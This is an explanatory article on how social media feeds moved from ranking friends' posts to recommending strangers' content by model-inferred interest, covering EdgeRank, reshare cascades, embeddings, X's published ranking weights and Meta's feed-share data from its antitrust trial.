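# What is lost when social feeds replace friends' choices with model-inferred interest

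## Feeds, social graphs and inferred interest

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. For about fifteen years, most feeds mainly showed posts from people and organisations the user had chosen to befriend or follow. Many now show a large share of posts from strangers, which a statistical model picks because the user's past behaviour suggests an interest in them. The two kinds of post are often mixed together.

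### Ties and behaviour

Suppose Ana is friends with her cousin on Facebook, follows the page of a bakery on her street, and belongs to a group for people in her building. Each of these connections is a tie, and the platform's record of all its users' ties is the social graph. A Facebook friendship is mutual because one person has to accept the other's request, but on X Ana can follow a senator who doesn't follow her back.

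When Ana's cousin posts a photo of a new baby, Ana sees connected content, meaning posts from friends, accounts she follows or groups she has joined. A video of a stranger restoring a rusty axe is unconnected content, because Ana has no tie to the stranger and saw the video only because a model recommended it. The terms come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted them in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), which rejected the U.S. government's claim that Meta holds a monopoly in social networking.

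The model recommended the axe video because Ana had watched two similar videos to the end, lingered on a third and sent one to her brother. Platforms record all of this as engagement. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the word for any score that rests only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Such a narrow measure is useful to engineers because a platform can tell within seconds whether Ana watched a post, but cannot easily tell whether it made her year better.

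A model uses Ana's engagement to estimate what she will watch or respond to next. That estimate is her inferred interest, and people in the industry often call the resulting map of users and subjects an interest graph. Ana never told anyone she liked old tools, and she might not have said so if asked.

### Three ways for a post to travel

Narayanan distinguishes three models of how posts reach people. The choice of model greatly affects who sees a post, such as a video of a home-baked loaf from a man with 200 followers.

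Under the subscription model, the video can reach only those 200 people. Facebook and Twitter both began this way, because in the 2000s neither had a button for resharing another person's post. Adding that button produced the network model. If five of the baker's followers reshare the video, and each has 300 other followers, it can reach up to 1,700 people, any of whom may reshare it again. This chain of reshares is called a cascade, and each step requires a person to see the post and decide that others should see it too.

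In the algorithmic model, the platform predicts which users will engage with the video and shows it to them, without relying on followers or the chain. In the pure case, the baker's 200 followers make no difference, and a celebrity has no guaranteed audience and no better chance at a large one than a stranger with no followers. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, comes close to this.

Narayanan presents subscription, network and algorithm as idealised types and says that almost no platform strictly follows one of them. YouTube mixes subscription with algorithm and has little resharing. Twitter before 2016 was nearly a pure network. Over two decades, platforms have generally moved from subscription to network to algorithm, and in early 2023 Narayanan placed Facebook and Instagram midway through the move from network to algorithm.

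### The social graph as a stand-in

The best-known explanation of why Western companies first relied on social ties to show people interesting things comes from Eugene Wei, a technology essayist who once worked at the video service Hulu. In *TikTok and the Sorting Hat* (2020), Wei wrote that using a social graph to build a network around interests was always "a sort of approximation, a hack". A user follows some people, and the app shows their posts on the assumption that the user will like most of them.

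The assumption held reasonably well for Facebook's first users, who were college students and intensely curious about one another. It weakened as the graph grew, because people are rarely interested in everything another person has to say. Wei gives the example of a reader who wants a blogger's thoughts on Apple but not on the Yankees. *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep* (2021) adds that the errors accumulate because people add ties far more readily than they remove them. Unfollowing someone you may meet at the office is awkward. On this account, ranking the posts only partly corrects a feed that draws on the wrong posts to begin with. TikTok avoided the problem by learning each user's tastes from their reactions to videos, so users didn't need to follow anyone.

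This is a persuasive account of entertainment, but it rests on a product designer's observation, with little measurement behind it. The closest it comes to a figure is a second-hand report. Friends at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, told Wei that time spent in the app doubled after the company connected its own recommendation system, and other contacts who had seen the data described a steep jump. The more important limit is that Wei judges a tie by how well it predicts what someone will enjoy watching, while separately observing that social networks also compete on status and practical usefulness. A tie that is a poor guide to Ana's taste in videos can still have brought her status or practical help.

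### From the News Feed to For You

Facebook launched its News Feed on 5 September 2006 (Fortune, 2016). Until then, users visited profile pages one at a time to see what their friends had posted. Many users hated how widely the feed broadcast their activity, and some protested outside the company's offices.

The first version of Facebook's feed already used an algorithm to select from friends' activity. Facebook then moved away from selection, and by autumn 2009 a series of changes had turned the feed into a real-time stream, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). That October the company brought selection back, telling developers in *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) that the home page would have two views. News Feed would show popular stories chosen by an algorithm, and Live Feed would show recent ones from a large number of the user's friends.

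Twitter kept a chronological feed for longer, showing users the newest posts first, with no model choosing among them, until 2016. In February of that year, it began placing selected tweets at the top, at first only for users who opted in. A notice about a delayed train is of little use if it appears out of order. Fortune (2016) reported that London's transport authority promptly complained that it could no longer rely on Twitter to deliver live travel updates, and said it would send fewer minor alerts.

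In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would again favour what friends and family shared over material from publishers and brands. He changed the product teams' goal from finding "relevant content" to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Narayanan reads the scoring formula behind the change as a deliberate attempt to favour friends even where that reduced short-term engagement.

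TikTok arrived in the United States the same year. Meta responded by adding Reels, short videos that a model recommends from accounts the user does not follow, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. In April 2022, Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that feeds "almost exclusively curated by your social graph" were giving way to feeds with more AI recommendations (Meta, 2022). He called the new system a "Discovery Engine", a phrase that Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app, also used in a staff memo. Engadget's *Facebook is planning a major redesign to help it compete with TikTok* reported that the added recommendations would come mainly from accounts users were not connected to.

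In July 2022, Facebook named its opening tab Home and added a separate Feeds tab for the latest posts from friends, Pages and groups, according to Meta's *Introducing Home and Feeds on Facebook* (2022). Instagram cut back its recommendations the same month after an outcry from users, but its head, Adam Mosseri, immediately said the cutback was temporary. In January 2023, Twitter, which became X that summer, introduced a For You tab that mixes posts from followed accounts with recommended ones, alongside a Following tab without recommendations.

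### What changed and what did not

For most of Facebook's history, friends supplied the posts and software chose which ones to show. Zuckerberg's phrase about feeds "curated by your social graph" can wrongly suggest that friends used to do the choosing and a machine does it now.

In 2013, Facebook's algorithm picked around 300 of the about 1,500 potential stories a median user had each day, according to the company's engineering manager in Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, still described a feed of stories from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, ranked by predicted relevance. Facebook (2021) even defended ranking as a service to friendship, arguing that without machine learning, acquaintances who post constantly could crowd out the people a user is closest to.

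Users also miss posts in chronological feeds. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Which posts they missed depended largely on when they looked.

Two things did change, including the pool of posts a feed draws from. Meta now publishes separate descriptions of the systems that fill a Facebook feed, both updated in June 2026, and the systems differ most in their first step. *Facebook Feed AI system* describes the system for connected content, which starts by gathering posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system that starts from a portion of all the public content on Facebook. Both systems then predict what the user will respond to and sort posts by that prediction. Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made the same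 distinction in 2022 when he wrote that ranking works on the limited set of posts from accounts a user follows, while recommendation works on everything on the network, which is a far larger computing problem.

The weight given to social ties changed along with the pool of posts. For connected content, Meta's list of signals includes how often Ana has liked or commented on her cousin's posts, how much she has searched for her cousin, and how many of her friends liked a given post. For recommended content, the list focuses more on which subjects she watches and for how long, though it still includes whom she has recently followed.

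Some cases fall in between. Twitter once showed people tweets from accounts they did not follow because someone they did follow had liked them, which Wei found confusing. Such a post reaches Ana through someone she follows, though she has no tie to its author. TikTok has been adding ties, and encourages users to import their phone contacts and their friends from Facebook and Instagram. The District Court noted Mosseri's testimony in the antitrust case that the two companies had "met in the middle".

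Feeds have replaced users' choices with models to different degrees. In a ranked feed of friends' posts, users choose whose posts can appear and a model ranks them. When a feed recommends posts from strangers, a model both selects and ranks them. The share of posts from strangers varies by app, and even between tabs in the same app.

### What ties may have done

A difference of degree can still matter a good deal if social ties were useful for more than predicting interest. The possible losses are in accountability, oversight and signals of value, and the question is which of these depended on ties.

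Signals of value are a platform's evidence of what its users care about. When Ana befriended her cousin, she indicated whom she wanted to hear from, and when the cousin reshared an article, someone who knows Ana had judged it worth passing on. Mignano (2022), a technology executive and investor, expects users to make fewer such explicit choices and more implicit ones. In *The End of Social Media and the Rise of Recommendation Media*, he welcomes the change as a better experience for the viewer. This is true only if viewing behaviour captures most of what the explicit choices conveyed.

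Replacing friends' choices with inferred interest changes who is accountable for a post appearing in a feed. An algorithm chose among the posts in the older Facebook feed, but each came from something a friend had shared, liked or commented on, as the Columbia Journalism Review put it. Ana could ask her cousin why she had passed on a false rumour, or think less of her for it. The video of the man with the axe came to Ana from the platform, not from anyone she knew. Whether the platform therefore owes her anything, legally or otherwise, is a separate question from whether she enjoyed the video.

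Oversight is the ability of users, and of researchers outside the company, to see why a feed contains what it does and to change or challenge it. Seeing why is nearly trivial with a chronological feed, because the user's connections and the time of each post explain everything in it. Ranking had already removed that simple explanation when all the posts still came from friends, so some of the opacity that people blame on recommendation predates posts from strangers. A fair comparison is between today's feeds and the ranked, partly hidden feed that most Facebook users had, which had many faults of its own. Facebook's purely real-time feed lasted only some months around 2009.

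## How each kind of feed selects posts

Suppose the baker with 200 followers posts his loaf video, and Ana, who does not follow him, later opens an app. A feed built on her ties and one built on inferred interest would score the video in much the same way, but they differ in how they select which posts to score.

### Ranking friends' posts

A friend-based feed starts with everything Ana's connections have recently posted or reshared. In 2013, the median Facebook user had about 1,500 of these items a day, few enough for a computer to score every one.

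Around 2010, Facebook scored them with a formula called EdgeRank. An "edge" was an interaction with a post, such as publishing it, liking it or commenting on it. A post's score was a sum over all its edges:

Score = sum of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity was an estimate of how much Ana wanted to hear from the person behind the interaction. The weight depended on the type of item, and the time decay shrank as the interaction aged. Facebook's engineers wrote these rules by hand, as Narayanan explained in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They based affinity on facts such as whether Ana had recently interacted with the poster, and gave photos more weight than text because they expected photos to be more engaging.

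In an invented example, Ana's cousin posted a baby photo yesterday. That post has an affinity of 0.8, a weight of 3 and a decay of 0.5, which multiply to 1.2. An hour ago a mutual friend commented on the photo, with an affinity of 0.5, a weight of 2 and a decay of 0.9, which adds 0.9 for a total score of 2.1. A text update that an old classmate posted a minute ago has an affinity of 0.1, a weight of 1 and no decay yet, so it scores 0.1. The photo goes to the top although it is a day older.

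Facebook soon replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. In 2018, it adopted a formula to promote "meaningful social interactions". A model predicted the probability that Ana would like, comment on or reshare each post. The formula multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and adjusted the total for her closeness to the poster. Narayanan reconstructed this from Facebook's public descriptions and leaked documents.

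Engineers still chose the weights, and their choices had large effects. In 2018 they made a reshare count 30 times as much as a like. The company then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

### How resharing carries a post

Reshares matter so much in a friend-based feed because only they can carry a post beyond its author's followers. Simple arithmetic shows when a cascade of reshares grows and when it dies out.

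If everyone who shares the loaf video shows it to 80 people, and 1% of viewers reshare it, each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average. The baker's own post counts as one share, the next round adds 0.8, the round after that adds 0.64, and the total approaches 5. At 80 viewers per share, the video stops spreading after about 400 views.

Now assume that 1.5% of viewers reshare the video, or one more in every 200 than before. Each share then leads to an average of 1.2 more, so each round is bigger than the last and the video goes viral instead of fizzling out. After ten rounds, about 32 people have shared it and it has about 2,600 views. After twenty, 225 people have shared it and it has 18,000 views. Growth continues until too few people are left who haven't seen it.

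These are averages, and luck plays a large part. Even at 1.5%, there is a 30% chance that none of the baker's first 80 viewers reshares the video, and about two in three such cascades die out. Narayanan illustrates this with two simulations on the same network. Users behave identically in both, but the post reaches far more people in one than in the other. Real cascades rarely get large. In one Twitter dataset he cites, fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets had 1,000 retweets.

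The threshold also lets the platform greatly affect how far a post spreads without drawing much attention. In another of Narayanan's simulations, a post reached most of a network. Making users 10% less likely to see it in their feeds barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. For the loaf video, a 10% cut in viewers lowers the average number of new shares per share from 1.2 to 1.08, so the cascade still grows, while a 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, so the cascade dies out.

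Once a platform ranks its feeds, the ranking strongly affects how many people get the chance to share a post, so a cascade of shares depends on the ranking as well as on people's choices.

### Matching people with posts

An interest-based feed starts from a much larger pool. Meta has put the number of items outside a user's connections at tens of billions. Software cannot carefully score each of them for Ana while she waits, so the first step, called retrieval, quickly narrows the pool to a manageable number of candidates.

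Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and posts. The closer a user's list is to a post's, the higher the predicted interest. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the first number represents handicrafts and the second food. Ana's list is (0.8, 0.6), the loaf video's is (0.5, 0.7) and a football clip's is (0.1, 0.2). A common way to measure the match is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. The loaf video gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 and the football clip gets 0.20, so only the loaf video becomes a candidate for Ana's feed.

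Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody decides what each one means. The idea became prominent through a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, when it released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions. Successful entrants used matrix factorisation, which finds a list of numbers for each user and each film such that combining the lists roughly reproduces the known ratings. The same lists can be used to predict ratings for films a user hasn't seen. Given enough ratings, the method picks out genres such as comedy without any information about the films' content.

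Netflix had only about 18,000 titles at the time, and Narayanan notes that the method is too slow for billions of posts. Platforms now generally train neural networks to produce the lists. A common design uses two networks, called towers. One converts Ana's history into a list, and the other does the same for each post. The platform can prepare the posts' lists in advance, so when Ana opens the app it only has to find the posts whose lists are closest to hers.

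The loaf video is new, so there is no viewer behaviour to learn from, and its position at first depends mostly on its content, such as the caption, language and images. As people watch or skip it, their behaviour becomes the main influence, and posts that attract the same viewers move closer together. This can link subjects that seem to have little in common. Meta gives the example of someone who likes posts about mountain biking and gets a recipe for trail mix, because other mountain bikers found such recipes valuable.

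Ana can add her cousin's posts to a friend-based pool by accepting a friend request, but she can add posts about bread to an interest-based pool only indirectly, by behaving like someone who wants to see them.

### Scoring the candidates

Ranking comes next, and it can be slower and more careful because few posts remain. For Facebook's short videos, a lightweight model first cuts the pool to between 10 and 100, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026). Other models then predict how long Ana will watch each video and whether she will finish it, like it or hide it. The inputs include what she has recently watched and how often other people finished the same video.

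A formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get one score. This is the usual method, but the numbers in this table are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Cousin's photo: prediction | Cousin's photo: points | Loaf video: prediction | Loaf video: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
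| Seconds watched | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 0.30 | | 0.575 |

The video of the loaf scores far higher than Ana's cousin's photo, even though she is twice as likely to like the photo and four times as likely to comment on it. The video scores higher only because of viewing time, which can accumulate while the viewer does nothing.

If the platform adds a closeness bonus of 0.30 to posts from friends, the photo's score rises to 0.60 and it ranks above the loaf. An engineer could also put the photo first without a bonus, by lowering the weight on each second watched below 0.00625. Ana's predicted behaviour stays the same in every version, and only the platform's numbers change. A ranked feed can therefore favour strangers even if users respond more warmly to friends, and the people who run it can reverse this.

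Predictions of what an individual user will engage with are rough. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He attributes this to people being unpredictable rather than to poor engineering. The predictions are much better in aggregate, which is enough to find the few thousand people likely to enjoy a particular post.

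### Trying out new posts and learning from the results

If a platform showed only posts it was confident a user would like, it would never learn whether that user also likes pottery, or whether anyone likes a video that nobody has seen yet. Platforms therefore reserve some places in the feed for posts that people may or may not like, a practice known as exploration. TikTok is notable for how much exploration it does.

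Exploration now spreads the baker's video, as his followers' reshares used to. The platform shows his video of the loaf to some people who might like it. If they watch, the platform raises its predictions of how much similar people will like the video and shows it more widely. If they swipe past, it lowers those predictions. These early viewers affect who else sees the video, although none of them has decided to pass it on and most don't know they are part of a trial.

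The platform then trains its models on the engagement it recorded, so this week's engagement shapes next week's predictions. This creates a loop, because the training data comes mostly from posts that earlier versions of the models selected. A post's position also distorts the data. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top of the feed, so engineers have to separate Ana's interest in a post from the effect of its position.

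*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of how such loops interact with the pool of posts. The main experiment had 1,000 artificial users on a social network for 30 simulated days. Each user who reacted or commented picked a post at random from a feed of up to 12, so users had no real preference for one post over another.

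When the feed ranked posts from the whole network by popularity, a few posts got most of the exposure. Early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly, even though they were random. When the feed reserved up to 60% of its places for followed accounts and ranked their posts by popularity, more posts circulated and early luck mattered less, but attention moved towards creators who already had many connections. A method that recommended posts that similar users had liked kept nearly every post and every creator in circulation.

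The simulated users had no tastes, and their network was far smaller than any real platform. At larger simulated sizes, the follower network no longer moderated the concentration. Still, the simulation shows that the same ranking rule can favour different people when it selects from a different pool. Drawing on social ties limits runaway popularity in some conditions, but it also helps the well connected.

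### Twitter's code in 2023

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, first in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, and again from January 2026. The releases have gaps, and one computer scientist called the January code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). They are still the most detailed public view of how a large feed combines friends' posts with strangers'.

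In 2023, each time a user opened Twitter's For You feed, the software selected about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of tweets. According to Twitter's engineering team, an average of half the tweets in the finished feed came from accounts the user followed. To choose among those accounts, the software used a model called Real Graph, which predicted how likely two users were to interact. The higher the user's score with an author, the more of that author's tweets became candidates. Real Graph was in effect a learned version of the affinity score in Facebook's EdgeRank.

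Twitter found tweets from strangers in two ways. The first, which supplied about 15% of the tweets in the home feed, was to look at what the people Ana followed, and people with similar interests, had engaged with. The larger source was embeddings, including SimClusters, which sorted users into 145,000 overlapping communities, each built around a group of influential accounts. These ranged from circles of friends with a few thousand members to communities of many millions for subjects such as pop music or news. When people in a community liked a tweet, SimClusters associated it with that community. Twitter was therefore still using the social graph to help choose posts from outside Ana's network.

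A neural network then scored all the candidates without regard to their source. It used thousands of features, or facts about the user, the author and the tweet, to predict ten kinds of engagement. Twitter trained it continuously on users' latest interactions.

Twitter also published the weights, which strongly favoured conversation. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that the first version valued a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to at 75. A version that Social Media Today later listed kept the 75 but halved the weight of an ordinary reply to 13.5.

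Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023) that Twitter kept these numbers separate from the main code because it adjusted them often. He found no prediction of how long a user would pause over a tweet, and he welcomed this because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. He also found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four.

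### X's code in 2026

X released a new system on 20 January 2026, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to update the public code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The system still draws posts from two main sources. A component called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts Ana follows, while another, Phoenix, uses a two-tower model to find posts from other accounts. The system then merges the two sets and ranks them with a single model.

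That model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. A language model takes in a sequence of words and predicts the next one. X's version takes in a sequence of Ana's past actions, such as likes, replies and shares, together with a candidate post, and predicts the probability of each action she might take next. The actions listed in X's May 2026 documentation (X, 2026) include replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and pausing over the post, which the 2023 formula left out.

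X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. The 2023 model used thousands of facts that people had specified, such as how often two users interacted. The new model has to find such patterns in the sequence of actions. The May documentation also lists no equivalent of the 2023 search through the engagements of people Ana follows, so the selection of posts by strangers now depends more on her own actions than on her friends'.

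Musk's description of X's feed as "purely AI", reported by Social Media Today, fairly describes how the model makes its predictions but poorly describes what happens to them afterwards. On 13 August 2026, X published the working weights and more of its filters, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The files contain many numbers that someone at X chose.

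*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through X's August code with the help of AI, is the most useful guide to how X's feed selects posts. The software gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and each second of viewing 0.004. X then multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. If the reader and the post's author follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

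We can apply these rules to the invented example if we count a comment as a reply and ignore the dozens of other terms. The cousin's photo scores 0.17 and the loaf video scores 0.15. The photo leads because X gives so little weight to each second of viewing. The discount for strangers then lowers the video's score to about 0.11. If Ana and her cousin follow each other, the photo's score rises to 0.47, more than four times the video's.

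X's bonus multiplies the predicted chance of a reply, whereas the closeness bonus in the earlier example was flat. A quiet friend whose posts Ana always reads but never replies to therefore gains almost nothing from X's bonus.

X gives much less help to friends' reposts. Its current scoring applies the 0.75 multiplier to replies and reposts from followed accounts as well as to strangers' posts. In the cascades described above, posts reached new people because friends passed them on. On X, if a friend of Ana's reposts the loaf, the repost brings it into the pool but gives it no advantage over a stranger's post there.

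After ranking, X runs separate checks for spam and other unwanted material, and it exempts a post from 26 of them if the reader follows its author. Some of these checks are deliberately broad and catch innocent posts by mistake. Such mistakes are easier to justify when the post comes from a stranger than when it comes from someone Ana chose to follow.

New authors get some help too. The August code could lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, such as the baker, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the limit had risen to 50,000 followers and the post went only to people who read its language.

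The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. It does not count likes or reports that have already happened, so the weights are not exchange rates, though people often read them that way. The report weight of −234, for example, led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference to a post's score. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that Ana will report a post, the post loses 0.023 points, about what it gains from a 5% chance that she will like it.

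X keeps changing these weights. By Mick's reading, the weight on a prediction that Ana will mark a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. By then, the weight on a like was 0.708. Mick and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* are unofficial sources, but they agree on several values that did not change, including 20 for a reply between mutual followers and −234 for a report.

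### Where people make the decisions

Both kinds of feed depend on human decisions. Users make many of these decisions in a friend-based feed, each about a single post or connection, whereas engineers make more of them in an interest-based feed and their decisions apply to everyone at once.

| Stage | Friend-based feed | Interest-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the pool | Users choose whom to befriend or follow. | Engineers choose how the model matches people with posts. Users influence it through their behaviour. |
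| Spreading a post | Each resharer decides that others should see it. | Nobody has to pass it on. Viewers' reactions change the predictions for other people. |
| Scoring | Engineers choose the formula, including how much closeness counts. A purely chronological feed skips this stage. | Engineers choose which actions to predict and how much each one counts. |
| Balancing friends and strangers | Users settle this when they choose their ties and when they reshare strangers' posts. | Engineers set any bonus for friends or discount for strangers. |
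| Giving new authors a chance | Existing followers decide whether to reshare them. | Engineers decide how many untested posts to show, and to whom. |
| Filtering | Staff write the rules, and users block or mute accounts. | Staff write the rules, which may be stricter for strangers' posts, and users block or mute accounts. |
| Adjusting over time | Users add and drop ties, and engineers revise the formula. | Models retrain on recorded engagement, and engineers decide what counts as success. |

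## How far feeds have shifted, and why

How much the engineers' decisions affect Ana depends on how much of her feed still comes from people she chose. On Facebook in the United States, friends supplied more than half of the posts people saw in 2021 and about a fifth in the first half of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, which published some of it voluntarily and produced the rest to defend itself in court.

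### Time and posts in early 2025

In January 2025, content from friends took up 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took both figures from breakdowns that Meta submitted as evidence at its antitrust trial that spring. The figures supported Meta's defence that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

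Over the previous two years, the share of time people spent on friends' posts had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. This implies that the shares were already small in early 2023, at roughly 22% and 11%. Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram, where people now spend most of their time watching them.

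Friends' share of the posts in a feed can differ a lot from their share of the time a user spends on it. Suppose Ana spends three seconds on each of four photos from friends and 20 seconds on each of six videos from strangers. Her friends supplied 40% of the posts but got about 9% of her time.

By the court's count, friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the posts people saw in Facebook's main feed, and 5% in Instagram's. A second Meta document put the Facebook figure at 25%, but the court suggested that this might include posts friends had reshared. If so, at least two in five of the posts people saw from friends on Facebook were reshares. The lower figure would exclude a stranger's article that Ana's cousin reshared, even though the cousin chose to share it.

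The rest of the content in these figures can include more than strangers' posts, because Instagram users also follow celebrities, shops and newspapers, and Facebook users join groups. Meta's quarterly reports separate these sources, but only for Facebook.

### Facebook's quarterly reports

Facebook began publishing its Widely Viewed Content Reports in August 2021, after a public argument about which posts were popular. Zuckerman (2021) reports in *What content is popular on Facebook?* that a Facebook executive conceded during the argument that he could not share the data behind his case. The first report put friends' share at 57%, which Stepanov, in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, presented as the result of Facebook's efforts to give friends and family more of the feed. Facebook's interest in a high figure had reversed four years later, when a low one suited it in court.

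The table gives each source's share of views in Americans' Facebook feeds. The 2026 rows come from Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The row for the end of 2021 adds together the figures for posts with and without links, which Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Report Reveals Most Popular Posts and Pages* listed separately. The next row comes from 3rd and Lamar's *Marketing Roundup* and appears to describe the last quarter of 2022. The 2023 row is the weakest. It comes from a copy of a Statista page, *Distribution of Facebook news feed content views in the United States*, which covers only posts without links, so the row gives a range to allow for the 4.8% of views that went to posts with links.

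| Quarter | Friends | Joined groups | Followed Pages | Unconnected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 | 57% | 19.3% | 14.3% | Under 10%, including "other" | – |
| Q4 2021 | 51.1% | 19.7% | 16.1% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Q4 2022 (probably) | Nearly 75% for friends, groups and Pages together | – | – | 16.8% | – |
| Q4 2023 | 45.1–49.9% | – | – | 23.3–28.1% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 19.2% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 39.0% | 12.8% |
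| Q2 2026 | 20.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% | 36.6% | 13.8% |

Meta also reported that 73.5% of views came from friends and groups in the second quarter of 2024. That figure does not belong in the series because, as Meta acknowledged in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), a bug made the share from followed Pages appear as zero. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish only twice a year from 2026.

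The unconnected share rose in each successive row until the second quarter of 2026, when it fell slightly. One quarter is too little data to tell a reversal from ordinary variation.

### What counts as a view

Facebook counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, according to the guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The same rule applies to videos, so scrolling past a Reel can count as a view. A share of views therefore measures what Facebook showed people, and is only weak evidence of what held their attention.

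The reports leave out advertisements and anything people see outside the main feed. They count a Reel that appears between two posts, but not the Reels someone watches after leaving the feed. They also leave out the carousel at the top, where Facebook has usually put Stories, the posts that vanish after a day. Leaving out those Reels makes strangers' share look smaller than it is across the whole app, while leaving out Stories does the same to friends' share.

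The categories overlap, since a friend can post in a group that Ana has also joined. Meta checks the categories in a fixed order and assigns each view to the first one that fits. Recommended content comes first and friends come before groups, so a friend's post in a shared group counts under friends unless Facebook recommended it.

A change in the categories is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. The December 2024 guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* described the first column as "friends and people followed". The current guide has only "friends followed". In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta said it had also renamed the Pages category "Public Follower" to reflect an internal change in how it tracks public following. If Ana follows the profile of a local journalist she isn't friends with, the journalist's posts may have moved from the first column to the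 third.

This could explain part of the steep drop after 2023. Friends' share of views fell from at least 45% to 19% in a little over two years, but in the trial evidence their share of time fell by only about a quarter between early 2023 and early 2025. The periods and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on comparing the 57% figure with the 20% figure.

Adding the friends and Pages columns avoids this problem, because posts that moved from one to the other stay in the total. The combined share fell from 71% in the second quarter of 2021 to 35% in the second quarter of 2026. So posts from the friends, public figures and organisations people are directly connected to lost about half their share of the feed, even if the loss of friends' posts alone was smaller than it looks.

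The "other" column adds further doubt because it grew from 2.5% to 13.8% of views. Meta attributes it to less common products, such as Events, and to logging discrepancies. Even if all of those views belonged to friends, friends would have supplied 34% of views in the second quarter of 2026, far below the 2021 level.

Meta still introduces its tables by calling posts from friends or groups that contain no links "by far, the most common experience in Feed". Those posts accounted for 34.4% of views in the second quarter of 2026, while unconnected posts without links accounted for 36.5%. The description was true in 2021, and Meta appears to have kept it after the numbers changed.

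Even so, friends, groups and followed accounts together supplied 49.6% of views in Americans' main Facebook feeds. Users chose these connections, although many are to groups and organisations rather than people they know.

### Other apps

TikTok has relied on inferred interest from the start, so it has no earlier friend-based feed to compare with. A TikTok executive testified that users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You page. They spend about 1% in the Friends tab, which shows only posts that mutual followers have made or reshared. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited these estimates, along with one that fewer than 10% of users import their phone contacts.

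The 1% probably understates how much TikTok users see of their friends, because time in the Friends tab doesn't include friends' videos watched elsewhere in the app. In a survey among Meta's trial exhibits, 51% of respondents said they used TikTok to watch videos their friends had posted, nearly the same share as said they used it for recommended videos.

In 2023, Twitter said that half of an average For You feed came from followed accounts. X has since replaced the system behind that feed, so the figure is a poor guide to X today. The court grouped YouTube with TikTok as a service built around subjects rather than friendships. Like TikTok, YouTube never had a feed of friends' posts for recommendations to displace.

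### The court's six causes

The court attributed the change on Facebook and Instagram to six developments, without estimating how much each one contributed.

The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Smartphones gave people another way to keep up with friends, and people often preferred messaging close friends in a group chat to posting for 1,000 acquaintances. Faster and cheaper mobile data then made it practical to watch video anywhere, and better AI let platforms search billions of posts for one that would interest a particular person.

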